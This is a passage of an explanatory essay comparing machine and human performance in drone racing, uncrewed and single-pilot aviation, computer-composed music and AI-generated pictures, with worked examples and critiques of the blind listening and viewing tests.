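Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time was 17.465 seconds. A drone with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 out of 25 about a fifth of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that Swift was the better racer. The ten losses are more informative, because Swift was slower in only two of them. It hit the opponent in four and a gate in the other four. Swift had no information about the other drone and flew as fast as it could even when well ahead, while the humans could slow down to protect a lead.

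Some of the speed came from quicker reactions. Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, while expert pilots averaged 220. At about 13 metres a second, Swift's average speed in its best race, a drone travels half a metre in 40 milliseconds and nearly three metres in 220. Swift also had the inertial sensor, while the pilots, standing on the ground, could not feel their drones move. But the pilots' cameras delivered 120 images a second to Swift's 30, and the pilots could carry on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do. A change in lighting could also make Swift's vision fail.

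The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 removed some of these advantages. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that the league's autonomous drones race through gates 1.5 metres square at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour, each using a single forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. Swift's camera unit had two lenses, which help with judging distance. *MonoRace* (2026) reports that the organisers offered a million dollars in prizes and held a contest for human pilots in the same space on the same two days.

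A team from Delft University of Technology won the contest between machines and then beat three human champions in a knockout. One network in its drone picked out the gates in the image, and software compared their positions with a model of the drone's motion. Another network sent commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second. The team did not control the arena, which makes the win more convincing than Swift's, although a knockout involves very few races.

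People still win under some conditions. In the tests described in *On Your Own* (2025), which used arenas without external tracking equipment, the human pilot took 5.04 seconds and the drone took 5.60. Safe racing among several people and machines remains an open problem. Still, on short courses with known gates, machines went from half the speed of a professional to beating champions in only six years.

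### Uncrewed aircraft in late 2026

Governments allow machines more freedom when nobody is on board. In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded its first production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics will build the FQ-42A and Anduril the FQ-44A. The prototypes had first flown only in August and October 2025, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*.

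Three companies are still competing to supply the software. They have begun the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The aircraft have barely entered production, but the Air Force has already raised its planned fleet size. It wanted more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and by September its goal was at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

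In July an FQ-44A prototype fired a real air-to-air missile at a simulated target. The software received the target data, but a person authorised the shot. The Air Force reserves that decision for people, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). General Atomics stopped test flights earlier in the year after one of its aircraft crashed, then resumed them, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). The production contract followed within months. By comparison, after two crewed Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the FAA grounded the type for 20 months.

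Pilotless cargo flight is at the demonstration stage. Reliable Robotics, a California company, flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, and in autumn 2026 it demonstrated a remotely piloted Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport. Its system handles taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing while a pilot on the ground supervises. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* notes that the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was on board at Albuquerque.

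In April Reliable Robotics promised to begin autonomous cargo operations that year. The timetable for full certification is much longer. Chief executive Robert Rose expects approval in 18 to 24 months for a version with a pilot still in the cockpit, and thinks moving the pilot to the ground could take at least three years, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million, surpasses $1 billion valuation*. Rose has good reason to be optimistic, so these dates are best treated as the earliest likely ones.

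### Why airliners still carry two pilots

In 2020 Airbus finished tests in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically, using cameras to find the runway. Airliners still carry at least two pilots, nearly eighty years after the C-54 crossed the Atlantic. Industries were often slow to adopt earlier machines too, but aviation law adds a further delay by requiring a maker to show that a system is safe before an airline may use it.

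For large aircraft, regulators generally require that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate a rate that low through test flights. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it flies *T* hours without failing is *e*^(–λ*T*). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, because *e*^–3 is about 0.05. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

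Makers therefore show by analysis that each part rarely fails and that no likely combination of failures is fatal. This works fairly well for valves, wiring and software with written requirements. It's much harder for a neural network, whose designers may not know which unusual inputs will make it fail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still working out what to require of such systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different uses.

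The calculations are also wrong when parts assumed to be independent fail together. In 2009 ice blocked airspeed probes on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, each began with a single faulty sensor that indicated the nose was too high, so software repeatedly pushed it down.

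Accident statistics can't settle how much safety a pilot adds, because they record cases where pilots make things worse much more reliably than accidents that pilots prevent. Supporters of automation can fairly cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after a pilot responded wrongly to a brief loss of airspeed readings. But pilots also deal with failures that no designer planned for. Earlier that year, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 just after take-off from New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River without losing anyone.

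### The dispute over one pilot

For now, aircraft makers are proposing fewer pilots rather than none. Airbus and the French firm Dassault approached EASA about the idea, and Airbus worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a plan to leave one pilot at the controls during most of a long flight. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* summarises the case for smaller crews: little happens in cruise, pilots are expensive and sometimes scarce, and cockpit crews have already shrunk from five in the 1950s to two. Airbus had expected the technology to be ready on some aircraft by 2025.

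EASA commissioned a study of flights in which one pilot sleeps for part of the cruise while the other flies alone. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in two flight simulators. It concluded that nobody could currently show that this was as safe as having two pilots on duty.

When one pilot flies while the other rests, nobody may notice that the lone pilot has become ill. In a simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice, and a colleague can also spot pale skin or odd remarks. The team found no sensor system as reliable. The resting pilot may not be able to help effectively at first, because people may think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The planned periods of solo flying lasted two to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots need a toilet break about every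 two hours. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot had returned.

Crews whose second pilot had just returned from a rest handled a simulated engine fire as well as other crews did, but the experiment was small and that pilot was already awake when the fire began. The makers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems. The study therefore shows that flying with one pilot has not been proven safe with known equipment, but it does not settle whether better equipment could make it safe.

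The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, goes further, arguing that automation can add safety to a crew of two but cannot make up for removing one of them. Its members' jobs are at stake, as are the aircraft makers' sales. Opponents of smaller crews gained another argument recently when the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, these aircraft had about twice the accident rate of some other Citations flown by one pilot. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison does not measure the effect of adding a second. The FAA also found falsified records and training that broke the terms of the exemptions.

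EASA has not ruled out smaller crews for good. It wants a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilot's health and alertness, and guards against security threats. Airlines would first have to use that equipment with two pilots on board, and EASA would consider a smaller crew only after data from those flights showed that the equipment made flying safer.

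## Music

Programs that compose music have never needed the kind of safety proof required before an airliner can fly with fewer than two pilots, because a bad tune harms nobody. Their results are hard to judge, however, because music has no clear measure of success like checkmate in chess or a safe landing in aviation. People also tend to confuse three tasks: playing notes that somebody else has chosen, composing a score, and producing a finished recording.

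The easiest musical task for a computer is playing notes it is given. A computer that sends 440 pulses a second to a loudspeaker sounds the A above middle C, and a program that changes the rate at the right moments plays a tune. Computers in Sydney and Manchester could do this by 1951, but a person had picked every note. Computers began composing scores about five years later. It took about seventy years for them to produce complete songs with convincing singing.

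### Random notes and rules

The first composing programs picked notes at random and threw away the bad ones. Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho of the computer maker Burroughs used this method for "Push Button Bertha", a popular melody first broadcast on 15 July 1956, according to Ames's *Automated Composition in Retrospect* (1987).

Lejaren Hiller, a chemist and composer, and Leonard Isaacson developed the same method independently at the University of Illinois. Hiller adapted a program he had written to study rubber molecules, and the two men worked at night on the university's computer, the Illiac. Their *Experimental Music* (1959) explains that the Illiac generated up to about a thousand random numbers a second, each standing for a note. The program tested each note against rules of composition and kept it or tried another. If no note could pass, it erased part of the piece and began again.

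Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 stand for the notes C, D, E, F, G, A and B, and the program has to write a four-note melody under four simplified rules. The melody must begin and end on C. No note may follow itself. After a leap, the next move must be to a neighbouring note. The melody may not jump between C and B, an awkward interval called a seventh.

| Random number | Note | Result | Melody so far |
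|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | G | rejected: the first note must be C | – |
| 0 | C | kept | C |
| 5 | A | kept | C A |
| 2 | E | rejected: second leap in a row | C A |
| 6 | B | kept | C A B |

The program is stuck because the last note must be C, but the jump from B to C is forbidden. The program erases the melody and starts again, and this time the numbers 0, 3, 2 and 0 give C F E C, which passes. Only 8 of the 2,401 possible melodies satisfy all four rules. A program that tested whole random melodies would need about 1,200 random numbers for each success, while one that tests after every note usually needs a few dozen.

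Hiller and Isaacson took their rules from strict counterpoint, the textbook method of combining several melodies. Each instrument's notes also had to fit the other three parts. The second movement of their *Illiac Suite* begins with random notes and adds rules in stages until all of them apply, so the audience hears the disorder disappear. A string quartet played the first three movements on 9 August 1956, and the full score came out in 1957.

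In the foreword to the score of *Illiac Suite for String Quartet*, Hiller and Isaacson call the music "a laboratory notebook" and not a work of art. They chose only the form of each movement, the tempos, and the octaves in which the violins and cello played. They took samples of the computer's output without picking the best, so the suite is unusually fair evidence of what the program could do.

### Markov chains

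A rule either allows a note or forbids it. For the fourth movement, Hiller and Isaacson used Markov chains, which give every possible next note a probability that may depend on the notes just before it.

| Present note | Next is C | Next is D | Next is E | Next is G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| G | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

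Starting from C, the program draws a random digit. A 0 gives C, 1 to 4 give D, 5 to 7 give E, and 8 or 9 give G. If it draws a 6, the next note is E. It then uses the row for E in the same way, and so on. The chance of getting C E D C when starting from C is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4.8 percent.

Hiller and Isaacson calculated their probabilities from the physics of overtones and the sizes of intervals. A programmer can instead count how often each note follows another in existing tunes, and a Markov chain built from those counts will imitate the tunes. But a chain that depends on only one earlier note can repeat an opening theme only by luck. With seven notes to choose from, a chain that depends on ten earlier notes needs a table of 282 million rows, and most would stay empty because no tune contains those sequences.

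Hand-written programs kept improving. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described an IBM program that wrote the three lower voices for a hymn in the manner of Johann Sebastian Bach, once a person had supplied the melody. Columbia University's director of computer music said he would have given it an A in his composition course.

### Cope's program and the Oregon audience

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, got stuck on an opera commission and hoped that a program could continue the work in his own style. He wrote Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, which he later used mostly to imitate dead composers. In *Recombinant Music*, Cope traces the idea to eighteenth-century musical dice games. In a typical game, players roll two dice to choose one of 11 versions of each of 16 bars, which allows up to 11^16, or about 46 quadrillion, different minuets. They all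 make sense because the composer wrote every version of a bar to lead into every version of the next.

David Cope's program EMI had to find interchangeable fragments in music that composers hadn't written to be recombined. It cut a composer's works into short fragments, recorded how each one led to the next, and joined fragments from different works where the connections matched. It also searched for patterns that recurred across several works, which Cope called signatures, and kept those intact. These methods preserved much more of a composer's style than choosing single notes could.

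In 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, one by the program EMI, and one by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer, according to George Johnson's New York Times report, reposted as *Silicon Bach*. Larson found it disconcerting that a program could dupe people. Almost forty years earlier, Simon and Newell had predicted that computers would within ten years write music that critics would value.

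Three pieces and one audience are thin evidence, but other audiences had similar trouble. At one of Cope's own talks, 27 people voted on which of three pieces was by Bach. Ten chose the real Bach, ten chose the program's piece and seven chose one by a human imitator, about what guessing would produce. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. Nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook each for the other, according to his essay on the program, printed in Outlook India as *Sounds Like Bach*. The teachers were expert judges, so ignorance of the style can't explain the result.

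### From a text prompt to a recording

EMI produced scores, and a human pianist supplied the touch and timing. Current generators produce the sound itself, which is a much larger job. A three-minute stereo song at CD quality contains nearly 16 million numbers, and listeners can hear errors in them as noise or a metallic voice.

*MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-made music, includes generators of several types. Meta's MusicGen works much like a large language model. One neural network compresses recordings into tokens, which are code numbers from a fixed list. Each token describes some feature of a short slice of sound. MusicGen needs 200 tokens for a second of music, compared with 32,000 numbers in the uncompressed recording. A second network, trained on recordings with written descriptions, takes the user's prompt and the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each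 possible next token. The program draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The first network then turns the tokens back into sound.

The Illiac did something similar in the fourth movement. The main difference is that the network calculates its probabilities instead of looking them up in a table, so it can take thousands of earlier tokens into account without needing a row for every possible sequence.

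Other generators use diffusion, as picture generators do. They start with random noise and remove it in steps until something matching the prompt remains. Riffusion applies this method to a spectrogram, an image of sound in which time runs from left to right, pitch rises from bottom to top, and brightness shows loudness. Software then converts the finished image into audio.

The best-known commercial services, Suno and Udio, reached the public in 2023 and 2024 and have published little about their methods. A user types a description, with or without lyrics, and gets a mixed song with vocals.

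### Can listeners tell?

The most quoted figure comes from Deezer (2025), a French streaming company that now sells software for detecting machine-made music. It paid the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Respondents heard three tracks and had to decide whether each was fully machine-made, and 97 percent "failed". Two of the tracks came from AI software and the third from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

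Deezer's announcement does not define failure. If listeners had to get all three tracks right, random guessing would fail 87.5 percent of the time, so a high failure rate is unsurprising. But only 3 percent passed, which is worse than chance. That corresponds to being right about 31 percent of the time on each track, if the tracks were equally hard and the answers independent. Probably either something about the clips misled people or many of them answered that they didn't know. Although the survey had 9,000 listeners, it used only three clips, so it is weak evidence about machine-made music in general.

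*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used a better design. The researchers, at a Brazilian public university, collected songs that Suno users had posted online and paired them with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each listener judged four pairs, two random and two made up of songs that sounded alike. A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, tested whether listeners were paying attention. Of 653 people who logged in, 308 passed the checks. They were mostly Brazilian volunteers, plus some of the 100 people the researchers had hired online for £2 each.

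When listeners named one song in a pair as machine-made, they were right 53 percent of the time on random pairs, not significantly better than guessing, and 66 percent of the time on similar pairs. Under the usual model of blind tests, 66 percent means that listeners recognised the machine-made song in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. Similar pairs were probably easier because listeners could ignore differences of style and compare the voices and sound quality. People who had played an instrument for over ten years or already knew about AI music did better.

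The result also depends on the scoring rule. Listeners could answer "both", "neither" or "cannot say", which were always wrong, and they did so 43 percent of the time. Counting those answers, only 34 percent were correct. The same experiment could therefore be reported as showing that listeners beat chance or that two-thirds of answers were wrong.

Musically trained listeners cannot always tell machine-made pieces from human ones. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, people with at least three years of conservatory-level training judged whether pieces came from a human or from a generator trained on a small collection in one personal style. They performed essentially at chance on the machine's pieces and misattributed most of the human ones.

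Comparisons like these can also measure the wrong thing. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a short review of the research, warns that recordings may differ in loudness, mixing and familiarity as well as in who composed them. An amateur's home recording might lose to a machine-made song because of a poor microphone. Still, the failures extend well beyond Cope's piano pieces, since the Brazilian test used whole songs with singing. Its machine-made songs dated from February 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to spot.

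### How much people upload and hear

Deezer runs its detector on everything it receives, which gives an unusually long series of figures for fully machine-made tracks.

| Date | Tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| About April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

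The 2026 rows come from CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026), Simpson's *Daily deliveries keep increasing*, and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Uploads doubled about every 4 months until November 2025, then growth slowed to a doubling time of 13 months. Machine-made tracks first made up more than half of a day's uploads in July 2026 (Belfiore, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, 2026).

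Hardly anyone listens to most machine-made tracks. Fully machine-made music accounts for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. One man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way, according to The Decoder's *flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new uploads*. If 85 percent of the streams of machine-made music are fraudulent, genuine plays of it make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all Deezer streams. But Deezer doesn't recommend these tracks, so people might play them more on a service that promoted them.

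Many listeners come across such music without noticing. In a second survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully machine-made music (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer found at least one such track in the libraries of nearly 57 percent of some 53,000 people who had just switched to it from other services. The groups were different, and a single track was enough to count, so the figures don't show how many users were mistaken.

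A few machine-made songs have done well. "Walk My Walk", credited to Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads in November 2025. In spring 2026 "Celebrate Me", made with Suno and credited to IngaRose, reached number one on the US iTunes chart. Simpson points out that few people still buy downloads, so it is unclear how many sales it took to reach number one. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music was AI-generated, is better evidence of an audience, because it drew over a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025.

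### Is imitation composition?

A program that can pass for Bach depends on music Bach already wrote. Igor Stravinsky, quoted in The Independent, expected that he would "try to do something different" once a computer had quantified his musical characteristics. On this view, composing includes changing a style, which a program can't do by recombining old music.

People imitate too. Students learn counterpoint by following the rules that Hiller and Isaacson gave the Illiac. Larson's piece in Oregon was an imitation of Bach, and nobody denied that he had composed it. These examples show that imitation can be composition, but they don't show that a machine can do what Bach did.

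Machine music also need not imitate known styles. Hiller and Isaacson wrote the programs for their last two movements partly to produce effects outside them. A critic could reply that the novelty came from the people who chose the rules. Pierre Barbaud, who was presenting computer-composed pieces in Paris by 1960, would have agreed and seen no problem. According to Ames, he argued that such music is human because rational beings produce it. This argument works well for a composer who writes the rules, but less well for somebody who types a sentence into Suno.

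In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter recalls that he had once expected composing programs not to find new kinds of beauty for a long time. He writes that it would be "a very dark day indeed" if music were reduced to pattern alone. The composing program EMI troubled him because it manipulated patterns and still moved experts, and he was left asking whether musical form and content really differ.

Some of the content may come from the listener. People often imagine a story while they hear music, even without words, and *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* found that attributing the music to AI can suppress this. If so, part of what people value in a piece depends on who they believe made it, and machines cannot provide that part by producing better sound. Blind tests deliberately exclude this effect. They are also poor at detecting originality, because listeners have no known style to compare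 unfamiliar music with. None of the tests described here tried to measure whether a machine had invented a new style.

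## Pictures

A viewer can judge a picture in seconds, so pictures are much easier to test in bulk than music. Researchers have run blind tests on them since the 1960s, and some recent tests have had tens of thousands of judges. The judges' accuracy ranges from far worse than guessing to about three-quarters right, and much of that range comes from the choice of pictures.

### Noll's Mondrian

*Human or Machine* (Noll, 1966) compared *Composition With Lines* (1917), by the Dutch artist Piet Mondrian, with a picture from a computer at Bell Laboratories. Mondrian's painting consists of short horizontal and vertical black bars within a rough circle. Noll's program placed bars at random inside a circle, each equally likely to be horizontal or vertical, and chose their lengths and widths at random within limits. It shortened the bars near the top, as Mondrian had. Noll adjusted the program by trial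 and error until the two pictures looked fairly similar.

He then gave photocopies of both to 100 people, 98 of them Bell Labs employees. Fifty-nine preferred the computer's picture. Only 28 correctly identified it, far fewer than the 50 expected from guessing, so people saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Many expected a computer to be orderly and took the more random picture for the human one. Only 13 percent of the non-technical staff were right, compared with 35 percent of the technical staff. The preference is less certain, since a split at least as uneven as 59 to 41 would occur by chance about one time in 11.

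In the 1960s, a computer could pass for a respected painter, but only in one very simple style, and only after a person had worked out rules for it. Schubbach, in *AI and Art*, questions the "human or machine" choice itself, because Noll had to do a lot of human work, and make it invisible, before anyone could treat the two as alternatives.

### AARON's rules

The British painter Harold Cohen went much further with hand-written rules. He worked on his drawing program, AARON, from the early 1970s until his death in 2016. Early versions had rules for drawing, such as how to close a shape, shade it and find an empty part of the page for the next one, but no information about objects. To draw a line, AARON set a target and made small corrections to the pen's direction on the way there, which made the line look hand-drawn.

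In the 1980s Cohen added rules about people and plants, including which parts of a body join, how far the joints bend and how branches divide. AARON could then draw any number of different figures in gardens without anyone choosing the details. But it had no camera and no examples to learn from, so if Cohen wanted it to draw a bicycle, he had to write down how a bicycle fits together. Turing had thought that giving machines abilities this way was far too slow, and after four decades AARON could still draw only a few kinds of subject.

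### Two networks in competition

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, learn from example pictures instead. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CAN*, explain the method before modifying it. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. A second, the discriminator, receives both real images and generated ones and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the quantity

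log *D*(real) + log(1 – *D*(generated)),

where *D* is the discriminator's estimate, and adjusts the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.1, the sum is –0.21, using natural logarithms. If the generator improves until both images get 0.5, the sum falls to –1.39, and the discriminator is only guessing. The generator never receives a real image. It improves because the discriminator's response shows which changes would make its output look more real.

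### From noise to a picture

Most picture generators of the 2020s use diffusion, the method that some music generators also use. It became practical with a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and two colleagues. Training begins with a real picture, to which the software adds random noise:

noisy value = √*a* × original value + √(1 – *a*) × noise.

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a lower *a* means more noise. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from –1 to 1, the noise is –0.5 and *a* is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (–0.5), or 0.18. The network receives the whole noisy picture and estimates the noise in every pixel. Training brings these estimates closer to the noise the software added.

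A good estimate of the noise lets the software recover the picture. If the network estimates the noise as –0.4 instead of –0.5, working backwards gives (0.18 + 0.24)/0.8, or 0.525, which is close to 0.6. But when *a* is 0.01, the same small error changes the pixel by about 1.0, half the scale. The software therefore can't go from pure noise to a finished picture in one step. It starts with pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, runs the network again, and repeats. The 2020 system took 1,000 steps. The early steps mostly settle the layout, and the later steps mostly settle the detail.

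Developers let text steer the process by training the network on captioned pictures, so that its estimate depends on the words as well as the pixels. At each step the software usually makes one estimate with the user's prompt and one without. It multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the estimate made without the prompt. If the estimates for a pixel are 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without, and the strength is 7, the software uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1, or 0.9. A higher strength makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety.

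Roser's essay at Our World in Data shows the pace with nine generated images. The first, from 2014, is a pixelated black-and-white face. By 2017 the faces were hard to tell from photographs. The last, from 2022, shows a Pomeranian in a crown on a king's throne, with two tiger soldiers beside it. A standard adversarial network of 2015 produced images 64 pixels square, and the network behind the 2017 face produced them at 1,024 pixels square. That is 256 times as many pixels, or one doubling every three months. But pixel counts only measure sharpness, and the move from faces to almost any scene was the bigger change. Each image in the series illustrates a different research paper, and researchers tend to print their best results, so the series shows what was possible rather than typical.

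### Blind tests of art

Elgammal's team tried to build a machine that would produce pictures in a new style. They trained an adversarial network on about 76,000 paintings in 25 styles and penalised the generator whenever the discriminator could easily classify its picture by style. Most of the results were abstract. Eighteen online workers then judged whether an artist or a computer had made each picture. In a second experiment, the judges answered five other questions about a picture before judging who or what had made it.

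| Pictures | Judged an artist's work, asked at once | Judged an artist's work, asked last |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 85% |
| The new network's pictures | 53% | 75% |
| Paintings from the Art Basel 2016 fair | 41% | 48% |
| An ordinary adversarial network's pictures | 35% | 65% |

The new network's pictures scored higher than the art fair's in both versions, but the order of the questions changed the network's score by 22 points, more than its initial lead of 12. Elgammal and colleagues had also left out art-fair paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, because these would have suggested a human artist. They concluded that people could not tell the network's art from work at top art fairs. That is fair for the paintings they kept, but the judges recognised the Abstract Expressionist paintings as human work much more easily.

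The best-known test is much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports an experiment that its writer, Scott Alexander, ran in 2024. About 11,000 readers judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. Of these, 24 were human works from the fifteenth century onwards and 26 came from people who make AI art. The median score was 60 percent and the mean was 60.6 percent. Under the usual model of blind tests, that mean implies that readers recognised the maker in about a fifth of cases and guessed in the rest.

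Style misled participants, who tended to attribute nineteenth-century styles to people and digital art to machines, although Alexander had warned them against this. They judged every Impressionist picture to be human-made except the Gauguin, which was the only one a person had painted. Sixty percent thought a painting by Ingres was machine-made, apparently because the Greek lettering on its temple looked like the garbled text that image generators produced.

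Artists did somewhat better. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found that people who called art their job or greatest passion, and considered themselves experts, averaged 66.9 percent, while those with no familiarity with art averaged 59.0. An artist friend of Alexander's who tried an early version of the test explained to him how she could tell that a picture of a ruined gateway was machine-made. Its ornaments did not look like worn versions of anything, and its arches trailed off for no reason. She thought a human artist who did not know what a detail should be would leave it vague.

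*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap between artists and others. Artists supplied 280 works in seven styles, and five generators made 350 images from prompts that software had extracted from such works. The 177 online workers generally could not tell the human works from the generated ones. The 3,803 professional artists did much better, and 13 experts did better still, though they sometimes took a human artist's mistakes for a machine's. The artists had volunteered through social media, and the researchers had picked the experts for their experience with AI images, so the study shows what skilled viewers can do rather than how well a typical artist would do.

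### What selection does to the results

Alexander excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and human pictures that would have been too easy to identify, such as those with legible writing. He also avoided the glossy "house style" of OpenAI's DALL-E. His test therefore measured whether people could recognise good AI art from subtle differences of style, and he warned that real life usually offers more clues. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) reports that 46 Polish students did no better than chance under some conditions. Its AI pictures came from OpenAI's own social media posts, where a company is likely to show its best work.

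Tests with photographs show the same effect. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately collected difficult cases. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, used answers from an online Microsoft quiz. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) covered pictures that varied widely in difficulty and had more than 50,000 participants, according to Kellogg Insight.

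| Test | Judges | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 165 | 54% |
| Roca and colleagues | over 12,500 | 62% |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | over 50,000 | 76% on AI images, 74% on photographs |

In the largest test, accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 percent, so an organiser could have reported almost any result in that range by choosing which images to keep. The mix of real and generated images also affects scores. The Microsoft quiz drew on 350 real images and 700 generated ones, according to PC Gamer. If players saw them in that proportion, somebody who always answered "AI" would have scored 67 percent and beaten the average player.

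These scores can't show progress over time, because each test used different pictures. Newer generators also don't always fool more people. In the Microsoft quiz, faces from the older adversarial networks still fooled about 55 percent of viewers, according to TechSpot's *Think you can tell a fake image from a real one?* *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) reports that people identified 72 percent of images correctly in a test of DALL-E 3, and had more trouble with paintings and cartoons than with realistic landscapes and people.

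### Taste and labels

The two most popular pictures in Alexander's test were machine-made. Even among the readers who most disliked AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite, close to the 52 percent expected from random choice. Four-fifths of those who chose one thought a person had made it.

People like a picture less when they know a machine made it. Gajewska describes a 2020 experiment by Ragot, Martin and Cojean in which viewers rated paintings higher for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label named a human artist, though the effects were small. Chen and colleagues review other experiments in which ratings fell even when viewers said the works were indistinguishable, and in which viewers lowered their rating of an image after learning that AI had made it.

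The image stays the same, so the viewers must be rating something besides its appearance. Researchers mostly point to the effort behind a work, its connection with a maker, and the belief that art expresses experiences a machine doesn't have. This need not be prejudice, since people also admire a runner who covers a marathon in a little over two hours and are unmoved by a car that does it faster. But viewers who call the same picture less beautiful because of its label are probably letting their opinion of how it was made affect their judgement of how it looks.

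Liking a picture may also lead people to think a human made it. Chen's team found that readers were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how the picture looked to everyone else and how often each reader answered "human". The difference was almost the same for AI and human pictures. Readers may have taken their pleasure as a sign of a human maker, or they may have chosen favourites from pictures they already thought were human. Alexander asked for the favourite last, so his data can't separate the two explanations.

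Noll found that knowing a computer was involved had no effect, but his experiment didn't really test labels, because he told people that one of the two pictures came from a computer without saying which. Most guessed wrong. He also suspected that artists might have reacted differently from the Bell Labs employees he tested.

Some critics doubt that the popularity of AI pictures means much. Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, reports the writer Max Read's objection that most of the AI pictures in Alexander's test were kitsch, and people like kitsch. An experiment with 50 pairs of pictures in *Human Perception of Art* (van Hees et al., 2023) offers some support. The AI pictures that one group preferred tended to be the ones another group could detect more easily, so pleasing AI pictures may share a recognisable machine style. Alexander similarly defends people who hate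 AI art, suggesting that they may be tired of the many nearly identical images online, which he left out of his selection.

### Screens and canvases

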